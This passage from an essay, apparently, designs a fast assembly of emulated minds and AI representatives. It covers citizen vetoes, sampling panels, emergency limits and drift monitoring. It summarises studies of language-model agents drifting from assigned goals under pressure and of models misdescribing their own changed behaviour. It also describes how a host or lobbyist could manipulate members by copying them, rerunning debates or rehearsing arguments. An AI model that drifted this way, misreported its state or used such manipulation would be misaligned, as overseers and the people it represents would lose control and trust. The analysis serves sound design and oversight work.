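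This works only if somebody other than the assembly's majority can add an option. Otherwise the assembly could offer only −8 and −9 and claim to have given people a choice. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) model a legislature in which the minority party has a guaranteed chance to amend the majority's proposal. In a fast assembly, the minority may share the majority's blind spots, especially if one company built them all, so the human chamber and a citizens' panel should also have a guaranteed chance to amend. They could describe what they want in plain words, fast members could turn it into legal text within minutes, and a human lawyer could check it.

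Citizens can't amend a proposal that the assembly never makes, so they also need a right of initiative, which lets them write proposals themselves. In Switzerland an initiative requires 100,000 signatures within 18 months. By March 2024 voters had accepted only 26 of 234 initiatives (Federal Statistical Office, 2024), although a losing initiative may have led parliament to make a counter-proposal before the vote.

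Speed gives the assembly an advantage here as well. Suppose the present law is at 10 and enthusiasts sponsor a proposal at 3. The assembly can work out the same afternoon that −2 would beat 3 and put −2 on the ballot as its counter-proposal. The sponsors should be allowed to revise their text once after seeing the assembly's, and it would then be in their interest to move to 0. Letting the slower side revise last adds a few weeks but removes the advantage of reacting quickly.

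Voters still have to tell the options apart. Lupia (1992) used a model that includes credible endorsements to study when busy voters can get what the majority wants through initiatives and referendums. A voter who hasn't read a pension bill may know that her union opposes it, and that may be enough for her to decide how to vote.

### How many votes people can manage

Few electorates vote on more questions than the Swiss. Le News' *Swiss votes initiatives and referenda a guide* (2025) counts 677 national votes since 1848, roughly one a year in the nineteenth century and close to ten a year since 1991. At ten votes a year, citizens would need 600 years to decide on the 6,000 laws that a fast assembly might pass in a single year.

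Swiss citizens challenge few of the laws that they could put to a popular vote. Bühlmann's (2024) yearly count, *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr (seit 2012)*, shows that between 2015 and 2021 parliament passed 41 to 72 acts a year that were open to challenge, and opponents forced a vote on 3 to 12 per cent of them. From 2000 to 2021, challengers won an average of 21 per cent of the votes they forced. The right is worth having even when nobody uses it, because a party that fears a popular vote has a reason to settle with its opponents beforehand.

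If opponents challenged the same 3 to 12 percent of 6,000 laws a year, citizens would face between 180 and 720 votes a year. To keep that to ten votes, the assembly could pass only about 80 to 330 laws a year, which it could do in one to three weeks. A designer who wants citizens to keep a real veto should probably impose such a quota. It would need a rule against combining many laws into one, or members would get around it that way.

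Ten votes a year may not be the maximum. Swiss voters have faced as many as nine questions on one day. But average turnout in 2023 was only 42.5 per cent, and evidence suggests that people rely less on their own judgment when the ballot is long. Stadelmann and Torgler (2013), in *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions over 160 Years*, studied 555 national votes from 1848 to 2009. When there was one question on the ballot, a canton was 46 percentage points more likely to accept a proposal if parliament recommended it. With three questions, the difference was about 9 points larger. Voters facing longer ballots also followed parliament rather than interest groups, which suggests that endorsements like those in Lupia's model may lose influence when people need them most.

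Those voters relied on a parliament that they had elected and whose work they could follow. If citizens of a fast assembly did the same, they would be taking the assembly's advice about its own laws, and they would accept that advice most readily when it had passed the most laws.

Software could vote on citizens' behalf. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, Schneier imagines an AI in everyone's pocket that votes thousands of times a day based on the preferences it infers. He then warns against expecting technology to solve the problem, and worries that people might forget how to run a democracy. As a check on a fast assembly, the idea has a more immediate flaw, because one group of AI representatives would be watching another and would have the same difficulty knowing what its users want.

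### A panel that reads 59 decisions

Citizens can't vote on thousands of decisions, but a few of them can read a sample. An official draws thirty people by lot, as a court does for a jury, and then draws the decisions by lot too. Suppose 5 per cent of the decisions are defective. By the same calculation as for random extracts from the debate, the chance of meeting at least one defective decision among 59 is

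1 − 0.95^59 = 95%

If 5% of an assembly's decisions are defective, citizens who read 59 chosen at random have at least a 95% chance of finding a defective one. With 58, the chance is slightly below 95%. The sample size needed hardly depends on how many decisions the assembly has made, so 59 is enough for 6,000 or 60,000. Finding rarer defects requires reading far more decisions.

| Share of decisions that are defective | Decisions to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
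|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If each statement of reasons takes an hour to read and three panel members read each one, 59 decisions take 177 hours, or about six hours per member. The panel could finish in a weekend, and it would probably find more problems than an open invitation to complain would, because few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents.

The panel may find no bad laws in its sample even when many exist. If 100 laws out of 6,000 were bad, it would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none of them. When it does find one, there are probably others, so it should be able to suspend that decision and order a larger sample of similar ones. The sample should be drawn after the vote but before the decisions take effect, and the largest decisions should always go to the panel.

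The calculation also assumes that panellists recognise every defect they read. If they miss half, they need to read 119 decisions instead of 59. Panellists need no training to recognise some defects. They can tell whether the statement leaves out the people who lose by a decision, whether the decision goes beyond the public mandate, and whether a member has broken a written promise. They can also send back a decision that comes with no reason, as in Schneier's example of an AI that strongly urges its country to declare war at once but says it can't explain why.

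The panel will need help to find other defects. A flood plan may depend on rainfall data that only an engineer would recognise as wrong. A tax formula may hide what Schneier calls "micro-legislation", wording that quietly benefits one person or group. He expects AI to write such clauses and thinks it can also detect them. Software can compare a clause with thousands of older laws, and panellists can usually understand what is wrong with a suspicious passage once it has been found. The panel should choose its own experts and rent its software from a company that supplies none of the assembly's members. Some defects will still go unnoticed, as when a law seems fair and well argued but turns out not to work.

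### What remains of the speed

Waiting this long for citizens seems to defeat the purpose of a fast assembly. The invented bill from earlier took a human chamber 300 days and a fast one 240, including 90 days of waiting for citizens. If opponents force a popular vote that follows the timetable of the Swiss civilian service law, those 90 days become 261 and the fast assembly takes 411 days, which is longer than the human chamber took without a vote. The human chamber would take 471 days with the same vote, so the fast assembly still saves 60 days, but 13 per cent is a modest saving for so much computing.

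Representatives can draft and bargain quickly while citizens take longer to consent, much as ratifying the United States constitution took longer than writing it. A fast assembly that spent a whole day on discussion could try out compromises for nearly three subjective years, and citizens would wait at most a day longer for a bill that had been examined much more thoroughly.

Most laws would also avoid the long timetable. If opponents behaved as they do in Switzerland, at least 88 per cent would take effect after the 100 days. Waiting for voters' consent may save time later. According to a Swissinfo article, the popular veto makes Swiss legislation slower and more complicated, but a new government doesn't immediately overturn what the voters have decided.

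However, drafting and consent are not so easy to separate. Weinberg describes a government that rushes 50,000 public comments through an AI system in 48 hours to meet a deadline. The resulting report may be tidy, but nobody has taken the time to understand other people's reasons. Citizens who first see a bargain when it is finished are in a similar position, because the members have had years to get used to the compromise and the citizens have had a month. Pauses during drafting would help, but the process would take more calendar time.

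So the reply works for an assembly meant to write better laws, but not for one whose only advantage was finishing early. Most of that second assembly's business would be better left to a human parliament.

### Emergencies

Because some decisions can't wait 100 days, Switzerland holds votes on certain acts only after they are in force, as a fact sheet from the Swiss Parliament explains. Under the constitutional article quoted in International IDEA's *Issues in relation to which referendums are optional at the national level*, citizens can challenge an emergency act if it is to last more than a year. Parliament passed nine urgent acts in 2020. Opponents of one of them, the Covid-19 Act, collected enough signatures to force a vote, and in June 2021 voters upheld it.

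A fast assembly could abuse an exception like this by calling ordinary business urgent. Unless the rules forbade it, the assembly could pass an act for 364 days, too short for anyone to challenge, and pass it again on the last day. It could take an irreversible step, such as erasing a database, that left voters nothing to decide. Or it could deliberately recreate Romer and Rosenthal's low fallback by making a hospital's funding depend on an emergency act, so that people would have to renew the act on almost any terms.

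Letting the assembly suspend things quickly, but not start them, removes some of these dangers. The exception would need further limits:

1. A human committee on permanent call declares the emergency. If it takes an hour to answer, members running at 1,000 times human speed have had six weeks to prepare their response.
2. The assembly may use only the measures on a list that the human legislature has approved in advance, all of them reversible.
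3. Each measure ends after seven calendar days unless the human chamber renews it. A new measure with the same effect counts as a renewal, however differently the members word it.
4. A citizens' panel reads every emergency measure, with no sampling, and publishes its opinion on whether there was an emergency.
5. After ten emergencies in a year, the human chamber must approve each further measure before it starts.

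An hour is too long if an attack on the power grid takes seconds. That case needs the kind of automatic cut-off described earlier, because a committee that approves something within seconds hasn't really considered it.

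## Detecting and limiting drift

Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so a member who changes hers may be doing her job, or she may be turning into someone her constituents would never have elected. Citizens with a veto can block her decisions one at a time, but they can't tell from a list of her votes whether she has learned something or become a different sort of person.

*Drift* is a change in a member's values or judgement that its original or constituents would not endorse if they had heard the same arguments. If they would endorse the change, the member has learned. Suppose the emulated harbour master now wants to move her town inland. The emulation has learned if the biological harbour master would agree after hearing the same engineers and families from upriver. If she would still want the sea wall, the emulation has drifted, perhaps because it spent eight months among colleagues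 who considered the town a nuisance.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) makes a similar distinction for people who talk to an AI assistant over many sessions. A change in a user's belief counts as revision when new evidence causes it and as drift when the assistant's bias keeps nudging the user, though the two can look the same from outside.

The distinction between drift and learning is sometimes unclear. Some things persuade people only through long experience. A member who has spent two subjective years answering prisoners' letters may hold views about prisons that no briefing could produce in her original, and it seems harsh to call that drift. Conversely, a manipulative speech might persuade the original as easily as the member, and the change would then count as learning under the definition. An examiner should therefore also ask whether the original still agrees after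 finding out how the speech persuaded her.

### How an emulation could drift

The most obvious cause of drift is time. A member that never pauses could live through millennia in a single term, and nobody knows what a human mind would be like after even 200 years.

Isolation makes drift worse. An emulation in an assembly doesn't pay rent, wait for a doctor or look after an elderly parent. Human politicians lose touch as well, but they can go home at weekends. If an emulation spent a weekend at human speed among its constituents, it would miss years of its colleagues' debates, so it would have a strong reason to stay at work.

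The members would also develop a culture of their own, with private jokes, old grudges and a shared sense of which ideas are respectable. This is more dangerous than one member's eccentricity because it shifts all their views in the same direction, and the majority vote with them.

Finally, somebody could edit the mind directly, even with the member's consent and for a kind reason. Suppose the harbour master asks for relief from anxiety, and the edit also makes her care less about floods. Afterwards she feels fine and sees no reason to reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may change their motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and that their new motives may then leave them unwilling to change back. They add that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them until they found its psychological weaknesses, then use those weaknesses against every copy.

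### Random steps

A simple model gives a feel for how drift might grow. Suppose a member's views move a random step each subjective year, and each step is independent of the ones before. Some steps cancel others, so the distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the time:

typical distance after *n* years = typical distance after one year × √*n*

| Subjective years | Running time at a speed ratio of 1,000 | Typical distance, with one year's as 1 |
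|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 1 |
| 4 | 35 hours | 2 |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 4,000 | 4 years | 63 |

Real drift could be much slower, because people have temperaments and lasting loyalties that pull them back after an unusual year. If a member moves a tenth of the way back to its starting point each year before taking the next step, its typical distance from that point levels off at about 2.3 times the size of a yearly step, however long it lives.

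Drift could also be faster, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose the assembly's culture pushes every member the same way by a tenth of a typical step each year. In the first year the push is too small to notice. After 100 years it has moved them as far as the random steps have. After 4,000 years it has moved them 400 steps, while the random steps have moved them about 63.

The push matters even more for the chamber as a whole. If 100 members drift independently, their average view typically moves only about six steps in 4,000 years, while a shared push moves the average as far as it moves each member. An examiner should therefore worry more about small changes in the same direction than about large changes in different directions.

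### Language models that lose their instructions

An AI representative built on a language model is guided by its training, its instructions and the text that has built up in the session, with no childhood memories to keep it stable. The session text can gradually outweigh the instructions. Researchers had noticed this by 2024. Ko and Geiping recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) that Li and colleagues found significant changes of persona within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. Baltaji and colleagues found that telling a group of models to debate made their personas less stable, so debate in an assembly could make drift worse.

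Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal under pressure. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 trading quarters it received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal without ordering a change. The drift score ran from 0, for an agent that invested as it would have without the pressure, to 1. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was emissions. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply. Emails that appealed to the agent's wish to be helpful, for instance to pensioners, caused more drift than blunt demands, and lobbyists would presumably soon learn to use such appeals on representatives.

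In a harder version, the agent had to pursue one goal for a while and then switch back to its main one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held its main goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Length alone didn't seem to cause the other models' failures, because most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the first phase with one token repeated thousands of times. The drift was stronger when they filled the record with examples of the agent replying in nonsense, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

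The agents also drifted more by failing to act than by acting. They bought the right new shares but kept old ones they should have sold. In an assembly, an examiner who looked only at votes would miss a member that had stopped raising its constituents' complaints.

Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others stated the correct goal but still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the share-trading test. The inherited record had a quite different effect in a second setting, a hospital emergency room, so the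 result may not apply directly to politics.

### Models that change their minds or their manner

Keeping to a goal is only part of representing someone. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about safety, had them debate a model that disagreed, and then asked again. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. In tasks where the choice of tool implied a position, GPT-5 changed in 40.6 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0 per cent. In a related test of one-sided persuasion, stated positions changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer.

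Some models changed their positions just from reading. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to survey questions on subjects such as gun control after studying long political texts. The figures don't separate learning from drift, since some of the arguments may have been good. But a representative that reverses half its moral positions in ten rounds is unlikely to be tracking what a particular constituent would conclude.

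A member might not notice that it has changed. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the persona of someone with strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit disorder, and ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. At three points the model filled in a questionnaire about itself, while other models rated how it came across. Five psychologists also rated a sample of single-turn texts, and their ratings agreed closely with the observer models'. On a scale from 0 to 36, the strong personas' own scores rose by 0.2 between turns 6 and 18, while the observers' scores fell by 3.5. The models described themselves much as before, although observers saw weaker signs of the disorder. In Arike and colleagues' trading test, by contrast, agents that had drifted usually stated the wrong goal when asked, which made the drift visible. An examiner may therefore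 find self-reports useful for checking a member's goals, but shouldn't rely on them for its character.

Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates their usual helpful-assistant character from other characters. They tracked the models' positions along it through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models barely moved while helping with code or writing, but drifted far from the assistant character in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. An AI representative might therefore keep its usual character while drafting a tax bill but drift from it at a hearing with bereaved families.

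Lu and colleagues also found that a model's position depended mostly on the latest message, and much less on its previous position. This doesn't fit the random-step model, in which each step starts where the last one ended. The finding suggests that a drifted AI member could sometimes recover as soon as the subject changed, but also that a single well-aimed speech could make a member drift.

### When the members talk only to one another

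Ko and Geiping's own experiment comes closest to a fast assembly. They had pairs of models argue for and against 20 controversial proposals, for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than the final replies from their self-debates. Results varied widely between pairs, from one that closed 68 per cent of the gap to one that moved very slightly apart.

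Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners' usual end point, while GPT-4.1 nano moved two-thirds of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as it often does. In a mixed chamber, the supplier of the model that moves least could therefore shape how all the representatives speak, even if that model persuades none of them.

Positions were less predictable than style. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutrality whichever side they had to argue, and some GPT models instructed to oppose a proposal came to support it, while Grok kept its assigned position. A citizen whose agent starts as an opponent and ends up neutral has lost some of her representation, even if the transcript looks civil.

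Models left alone for long enough can also start producing very strange output. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 report that over 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

All these tests are short by an assembly's standards. At a speed ratio of 1,000, 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, amount to about half a minute of debate, so even the longest of these experiments provides little evidence about a member's first hour.

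### Restarting from a saved state

The simplest remedy is to stop a member before it has changed much and restart it from a saved state. With a limit of one subjective year, a member running continuously at a speed ratio of 1,000 restarts every 8.8 hours, or about 4,000 times in a four-year term. In the random-step model, its typical distance from the saved state never exceeds 1.

But each restart erases a year of learning. The fresh copy doesn't know which compromises failed or which colleague breaks promises, so somebody has to brief it, and whoever writes the briefing gains a great deal of power. A year of debate at 72,000 words a day comes to 26 million words, so a 100,000-word briefing has room for only one word in 263. An author who wanted the harbour master to support the sea wall could probably bring that about by choosing which true facts to include.

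Speed helps a little. If the fresh copy spends its first subjective month reading for eight hours a day, it can read 3.6 million words, or about one in seven. That takes only 44 minutes of calendar time, but a twelfth of the copy's year. The losing side in each major debate should also write part of the briefing.

It would be easy to give a fresh AI representative the whole record, since a model can read it quickly. But Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a fresh model may pick up the drift along with the facts, which could defeat the purpose of using one. Cutting the record down to agreed facts should help, but someone would have to do that.

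Running the assembly less avoids much of this trouble. Under the mandate's limit of four subjective years between elections, a member restarts three times a term instead of 4,000. Even without restarts, its typical distance at the end of the term would be 2.

### Short-lived copies and what they are owed

The idea of governing through restarts goes back at least to *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), which discusses groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. All copies of one saved state begin with the same loyalties, so an operator could test some of them exhaustively, with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and then trust the rest. The copies would consent to being deleted after a short time, before their values could diverge. When a job needed longer preparation,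 the operator would save a new state after a copy had learned what it needed, and make further copies from that.

The new saved state is a problem for a legislature because it keeps the year's drift along with the year's learning. If each copy starts from the state its predecessor reached, the member drifts just as far as it would have without restarts.

Shulman had soldiers, police and officials in mind, who mostly carry out decisions. Legislators have to reconsider decisions, so perfectly stable values are less clearly an advantage in them. He also saw that the same method could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Loyalty tests have the same weakness in an assembly, since somebody has to decide what the members should be loyal to. It is tolerable to test whether a member still resembles its original, but not whether it still supports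 the government.

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that the method would have greater drawbacks than Shulman thought. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge again, so a system that keeps only one version would lose most of what they learned. Hanson also doubts that values sit in one separable part of a mind that an inspector could easily check. If he is right, an examiner has to infer drift from behaviour, which takes longer and misses more.

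Replacing a member with an earlier copy also means ending the current one. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a survey he cites, philosophers split almost evenly on whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Losing a whole year is a much greater loss than losing an evening, since the member may have changed its mind about dying, made friends, or finished work it was proud of.

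Hanson suggests that emulations could agree to such terms before they are created. That is better than no consent, but the person who agreed hasn't lived the year that would be deleted. Relying on such consent would also make the chamber less representative, because people who don't mind being deleted are probably unusual in other ways.

Storing the copy is kinder than deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving the states of early AI systems so that society can compensate them later, when it is safer to do so. An assembly could likewise promise its former members a retirement at human speed. If each of 100 members is run four times per term, the assembly would have to save 400 states, at perhaps 1 to 3 petabytes each. Restarting every member every 8.8 hours would raise the total to 400,000, which few governments would pay to store, let alone run.

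### Asking an earlier self

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. This safeguard suits deliberate edits particularly well. A state saved before the harbour master's anxiety treatment still worries about floods, so it can judge the treatment without the new motives that would lead it to defend the treatment.

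To check for gradual drift, the host would run the member's saved state from last year and let this earlier version question the present member for a subjective week, which takes ten minutes of calendar time. The host would then ask the earlier version which changes it accepts. If it approves, the present member's state becomes the new saved state, and the member keeps what it has learned.

The procedure takes little computing, but it has two weaknesses. The present member knows exactly how to persuade its earlier self, because it used to be that person. Changes can also add up, with each year's state approving a small step, until the member holds views that the first state would have found appalling. Giving the veto to the first state prevents this, but that state falls further behind events every year and may reject sensible changes because it doesn't understand them. A reasonable compromise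 is to let last year's state approve ordinary changes and bring back the first state before each election.

### Asking the original

Comparing a member with the person it was copied from is the best check on whether it still makes sense to someone with ordinary concerns, because that person has lived outside the assembly since the copying. The examiner gives her a fair account of the year's arguments, asks her and the member the same policy questions, and counts how often they agree. A saved state of the member has not lived outside since then, so giving it the same briefing helps to separate the possible causes of any disagreement.

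| Who has changed position | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The member, the briefed saved state and the briefed original | Learning |
| Only the member | Drift, or experience that the briefing couldn't convey |
| The member and the briefed saved state | The original's life since the copying has changed how she responds, or the copy was inaccurate from the start |
| Only the original | The original has changed and the member is out of date |

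The same comparison can be made for an AI representative. Its user takes the place of the original, and a fresh run of the model, given only its first instructions, takes the place of the saved state.

The comparison mainly takes up the original's time, but it also slows the assembly down. If she listens to evidence for 40 hours, she hears 360,000 words, or one in 73 of the year's debate. Shulman (2012) argues in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that human supervision of untrusted emulations creates bottlenecks and reduces the speed-up. An assembly that runs for 8.8 hours at a speed ratio of 1,000 and then waits a week for the comparison has an average speed ratio of only about 50.

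### Rotation and firmer training

Replacing members regularly limits how far any one of them can drift, but it does less to stop the assembly's culture from drifting. If a quarter of the seats are refilled every subjective year, nobody from the first chamber is left after four subjective years, but each group of newcomers has learned how to behave from the members already there. Replacing everyone at once ends that culture but loses everything the members knew, which gives power back to whoever writes the briefing for their replacements. More frequent rotation also requires more elections or more originals willing to be emulated.

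Developers can train AI members to drift less, though this doesn't always work. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers in long civic meetings and measured how much a classifier's ability to identify them changed between early and late in the meeting. The average change was 0.128 with instructions alone and 0.080 with training on real speakers' words. Training helped in 12 of 18 comparisons.

Lu and colleagues tried a more direct method, which prevents a model's internal activity from moving too far from its usual assistant character. It cut harmful answers to manipulative prompts by nearly 60 per cent without making the models worse at standard tests. But the method would not suit representatives as it stands, because an agent for a blunt farmer would stop sounding like the farmer if it were kept close to a polite assistant, and every other member of the assembly would be pulled towards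 the same character. Developers would have to keep each agent close to its own user instead, and nobody has shown how to do that.

### When the original changes and the member does not

The remedies so far all keep a member's views fixed, which is a mistake if the person it represents has changed theirs. Suppose the harbour master's town floods in the second year of her emulation's term. She spends a month in a sports hall with her neighbours and decides that they should leave the coast. Her emulation is restarted each year from a state saved before the flood, so it keeps voting for the wall and no longer represents her, even though it hasn't drifted.

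AI systems already show a version of this problem. Myakala and colleagues tested seven models, most of them now old, on 2,400 simulated relationships between a user and an assistant. The models that adapted most to their users were poor at resisting drift, and those that resisted it tended to miss real changes in the user's views. Menon and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed an agent's instructions halfway through a task. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

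Whether the member should follow depends on whose authority it has. An AI representative speaks for its user, so it should update when she changes her mind, and ask her whenever it isn't sure. An elected emulation speaks for the voters, who chose the harbour master as she was on election day, so her later opinions carry no special weight. But the flood may have changed the voters too, and that should count. The emulation should be given a briefing that includes their own accounts, and the duty to refer back lets them change its instructions. If it still can't understand why they want to leave, they need a new member.

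### A monitoring schedule

Suppose an assembly with a speed ratio of 1,000 runs for 44 minutes a month, as the mandate allows. Each session then lasts one subjective month, so the members experience one subjective year per calendar year, and the checks can take place while they are paused. The thresholds below are untested starting points.

| When | Check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| After each session | The member answers a fixed set of questions about its aims and worries | Its answers differ from its first ones by more than two fresh copies' answers usually differ |
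| After each session | Raters who don't know the dates compare its recent speeches with early ones | They can reliably tell which are recent from the values expressed |
| Before each major vote, for AI representatives | A fresh run with the same instructions and a neutral list of facts casts the same vote | The two votes differ |
| Every year | The member and its briefed original answer 200 new policy questions | Agreement is 9 percentage points lower than when the member took office |
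| Before each election | The first saved state and the original review the whole term | Either rejects a change in the member's basic values |

The fixed questions follow *SPASM* (2026), which asks a simulated person questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" at set points in a conversation and measures how much each answer differs from the first. These questions are easy to run, but they miss the kind of change Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found, so the raters have to look at behaviour too. They should also look for subjects the member no longer raises.

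Crossing a monthly threshold should trigger an early comparison with the original. If an AI member's vote differs from the fresh run's, the member should abstain until its user has seen both sets of reasons. A member that crosses the yearly threshold should be tested again with new questions before anyone suspends it. If a member agreed with its original on 76 per cent of questions at the start, a fall of 9 points could happen by chance in about two of every 100 tests, so a chamber of 100 would have about two false alarms a year.

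The examiner also has to check the members as a group. If 100 members drifted independently, about 50 would move each way on any question, and 65 or more would move the same way on fewer than one question in 200. If this happens on more than five of the 200 questions, the whole assembly should stop, even if every member has passed individually. It should also stop if the briefed originals would have reversed three of the year's ten most important decisions, not counting close ones.

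A suspended member should be paused and its present state stored. It may have learned something that the briefing failed to convey, so it should be able to make its case to its constituents before they decide whether to keep it. Until they decide, its seat should stay empty, and the human chamber should review any decision since the last clean test that depended on its vote. An earlier saved state should not automatically fill the seat, because anyone able to trigger a suspension could then choose the version of the member whose views suited them.

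## Keeping control of the hardware from becoming control of the assembly

Anyone who can choose which copy of a member takes a seat can choose how that member votes. The host can always do this because it can stop, read and alter anything on its machines. Human legislatures also depend on electricians and caretakers, but maintaining the building doesn't give those workers the ability to change a senator's mind.

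### What a host can do

| Power | How the host could use it | Nearest thing for a human legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop a member just before a close vote | Arresting her on her way to the chamber |
| Slow | Give one party less time to prepare | Locking its researchers out of the library |
| Copy | Question a duplicate in private, or practise arguments on it | None |
| Restore | Return her to an earlier saved state, so that she forgets a discovery | None |
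| Edit | Make her more timid or more trusting | Drugging her, though far less precisely |
| Feed false information | Show her forged letters from constituents | Forgery, which she could check by going home |

A party would find it hard to notice that the host had slowed it down. Suppose two parties have one calendar day to prepare for a vote at a speed ratio of 1,000, and the host slows one of them by 10 per cent. The slowed party gets 900 subjective days instead of 1,000, the same loss as if the host had paused it for two hours and 24 minutes. In a joint debate, its members might notice their opponents talking about 11 per cent faster than usual. While preparing on their own, they would have no such comparison, and their virtual clocks would slow down along with their thoughts.

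Members could get the time from a clock outside the host's control, which would sign each reading cryptographically to prevent forgery. This would catch a host that made little effort to deceive them, but a determined host could edit a member's memory of what a genuine signature looks like. The important records therefore have to be kept and compared outside the host's machines.

The host could also restore the whole chamber to an earlier state and rerun a debate until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a bill would pass in three out of ten runs of the debate, depending on small accidents such as who speaks first. If the members reject it, the host returns them all to that morning's saved states, and they debate it again with no memory of the first debate. The bill has a 97 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts. At a speed ratio of 1,000, ten eight-hour debates take less than five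 minutes.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison, copy, mistreat or kill digital minds inside a computer without anyone else seeing, and they suggest something like child protective services for these minds. A digital legislator treated this way might be unable to tell anyone, or might not know that anything was wrong.

### Rehearsed persuasion

Bostrom and Shulman warn about experiments on exact copies, which could include rehearsing an argument until it works. Suppose a minister wants the emulated harbour master's vote, and each of his arguments has a 1 per cent chance of winning it. In a human parliament he would get a few attempts before she started avoiding him. The host can copy her, try an argument on the copy for a subjective hour, delete the copy and try the next argument on a new one. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95 per cent.

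The 300 rehearsals take 18 minutes at a speed ratio of 1,000 if the host runs them one after another, or 3.6 seconds if it has enough machines to run them side by side. The host would also have created and deleted up to 300 people to win one vote.

The harbour master then hears one excellent speech, which could be entirely true, and knows nothing of the 299 failures. If her circumstances exactly match the copy's, she will respond as the copy did, because the same calculation from the same starting point gives the same result. A colleague's interruption might change her response, but the host can rehearse interruptions too and pick an argument that works despite most of them.

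AI representatives are more exposed than emulated ones because a lobbyist may be able to copy them without the host's help. Anyone who can rent the same language model and obtain a representative's instructions and memory can build a close copy. Publishing the instructions would help citizens check their representative, but it would also help lobbyists build a copy to practise on.

The extra copies would show up in the host's electricity use. If an assembly has 100 members and the host runs 300 copies beside them at the same speed, its machines will use roughly four times as much electricity. After a suspicious vote, an examiner could also, with a member's consent, put the argument in plain words to a fresh copy of that member. If only the original wording persuades the copy, somebody may have rehearsed the speech on other copies.

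### Parliamentary privilege for software

Legislatures gained many of their protections through conflicts with executives. In 1642 Charles I entered the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five members, who had already escaped. In Germany today, police need parliament's permission to arrest a member unless they catch him during the offence or by the end of the following day. They also need permission from the parliament's president to search its building. Many legislatures draw up their own budgets, so a government can't easily deprive them of staff and paper.

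For a member who is software, immunity from arrest would mean that the host may not pause, slow, copy, restore, edit or delete her without permission. The human chamber should grant that permission by public vote, because a majority in the assembly might want a rival paused. In an emergency that leaves no time for a vote, such as a fire in the machine room, the host could pause the members, but only all of them at once, so that no party gained from it.

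Control of the premises would mean that the assembly's officials, not the host's technicians, decide who touches the machines. In 2008, British police searched the parliamentary office of Damian Green, an opposition MP, without a warrant because the official in charge of security had consented. A technician under similar pressure might allow much more than a search. Control of the budget would mean paying the host in advance to run every member at the same speed for a whole term, so that no one could use an unpaid bill as a reason to slow the opposition.

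Pausing the whole assembly resembles prorogation, by which a British government ends a session of Parliament. In 2019 the Supreme Court annulled a five-week prorogation because the government had no good reason for it. The assembly's timetable should therefore be set by law, and the host should have no power to cancel a session.

Immunity can also protect people who deserve prosecution. Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) describes pressure on Albania's governing majority to lift the immunity of Belinda Balluku, a deputy prime minister whom an anti-corruption court had suspended. A fast assembly would have the same problem if its majority could shield a member that had taken bribes, which is another reason to let a different chamber decide whether to lift immunity.

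A legal right against being slowed or edited does little to protect a member unless somebody can detect the violation. When police arrest a human legislator, her colleagues can see that she is absent, but a member whom the host has slowed or edited still attends and votes.

### Albania's virtual minister

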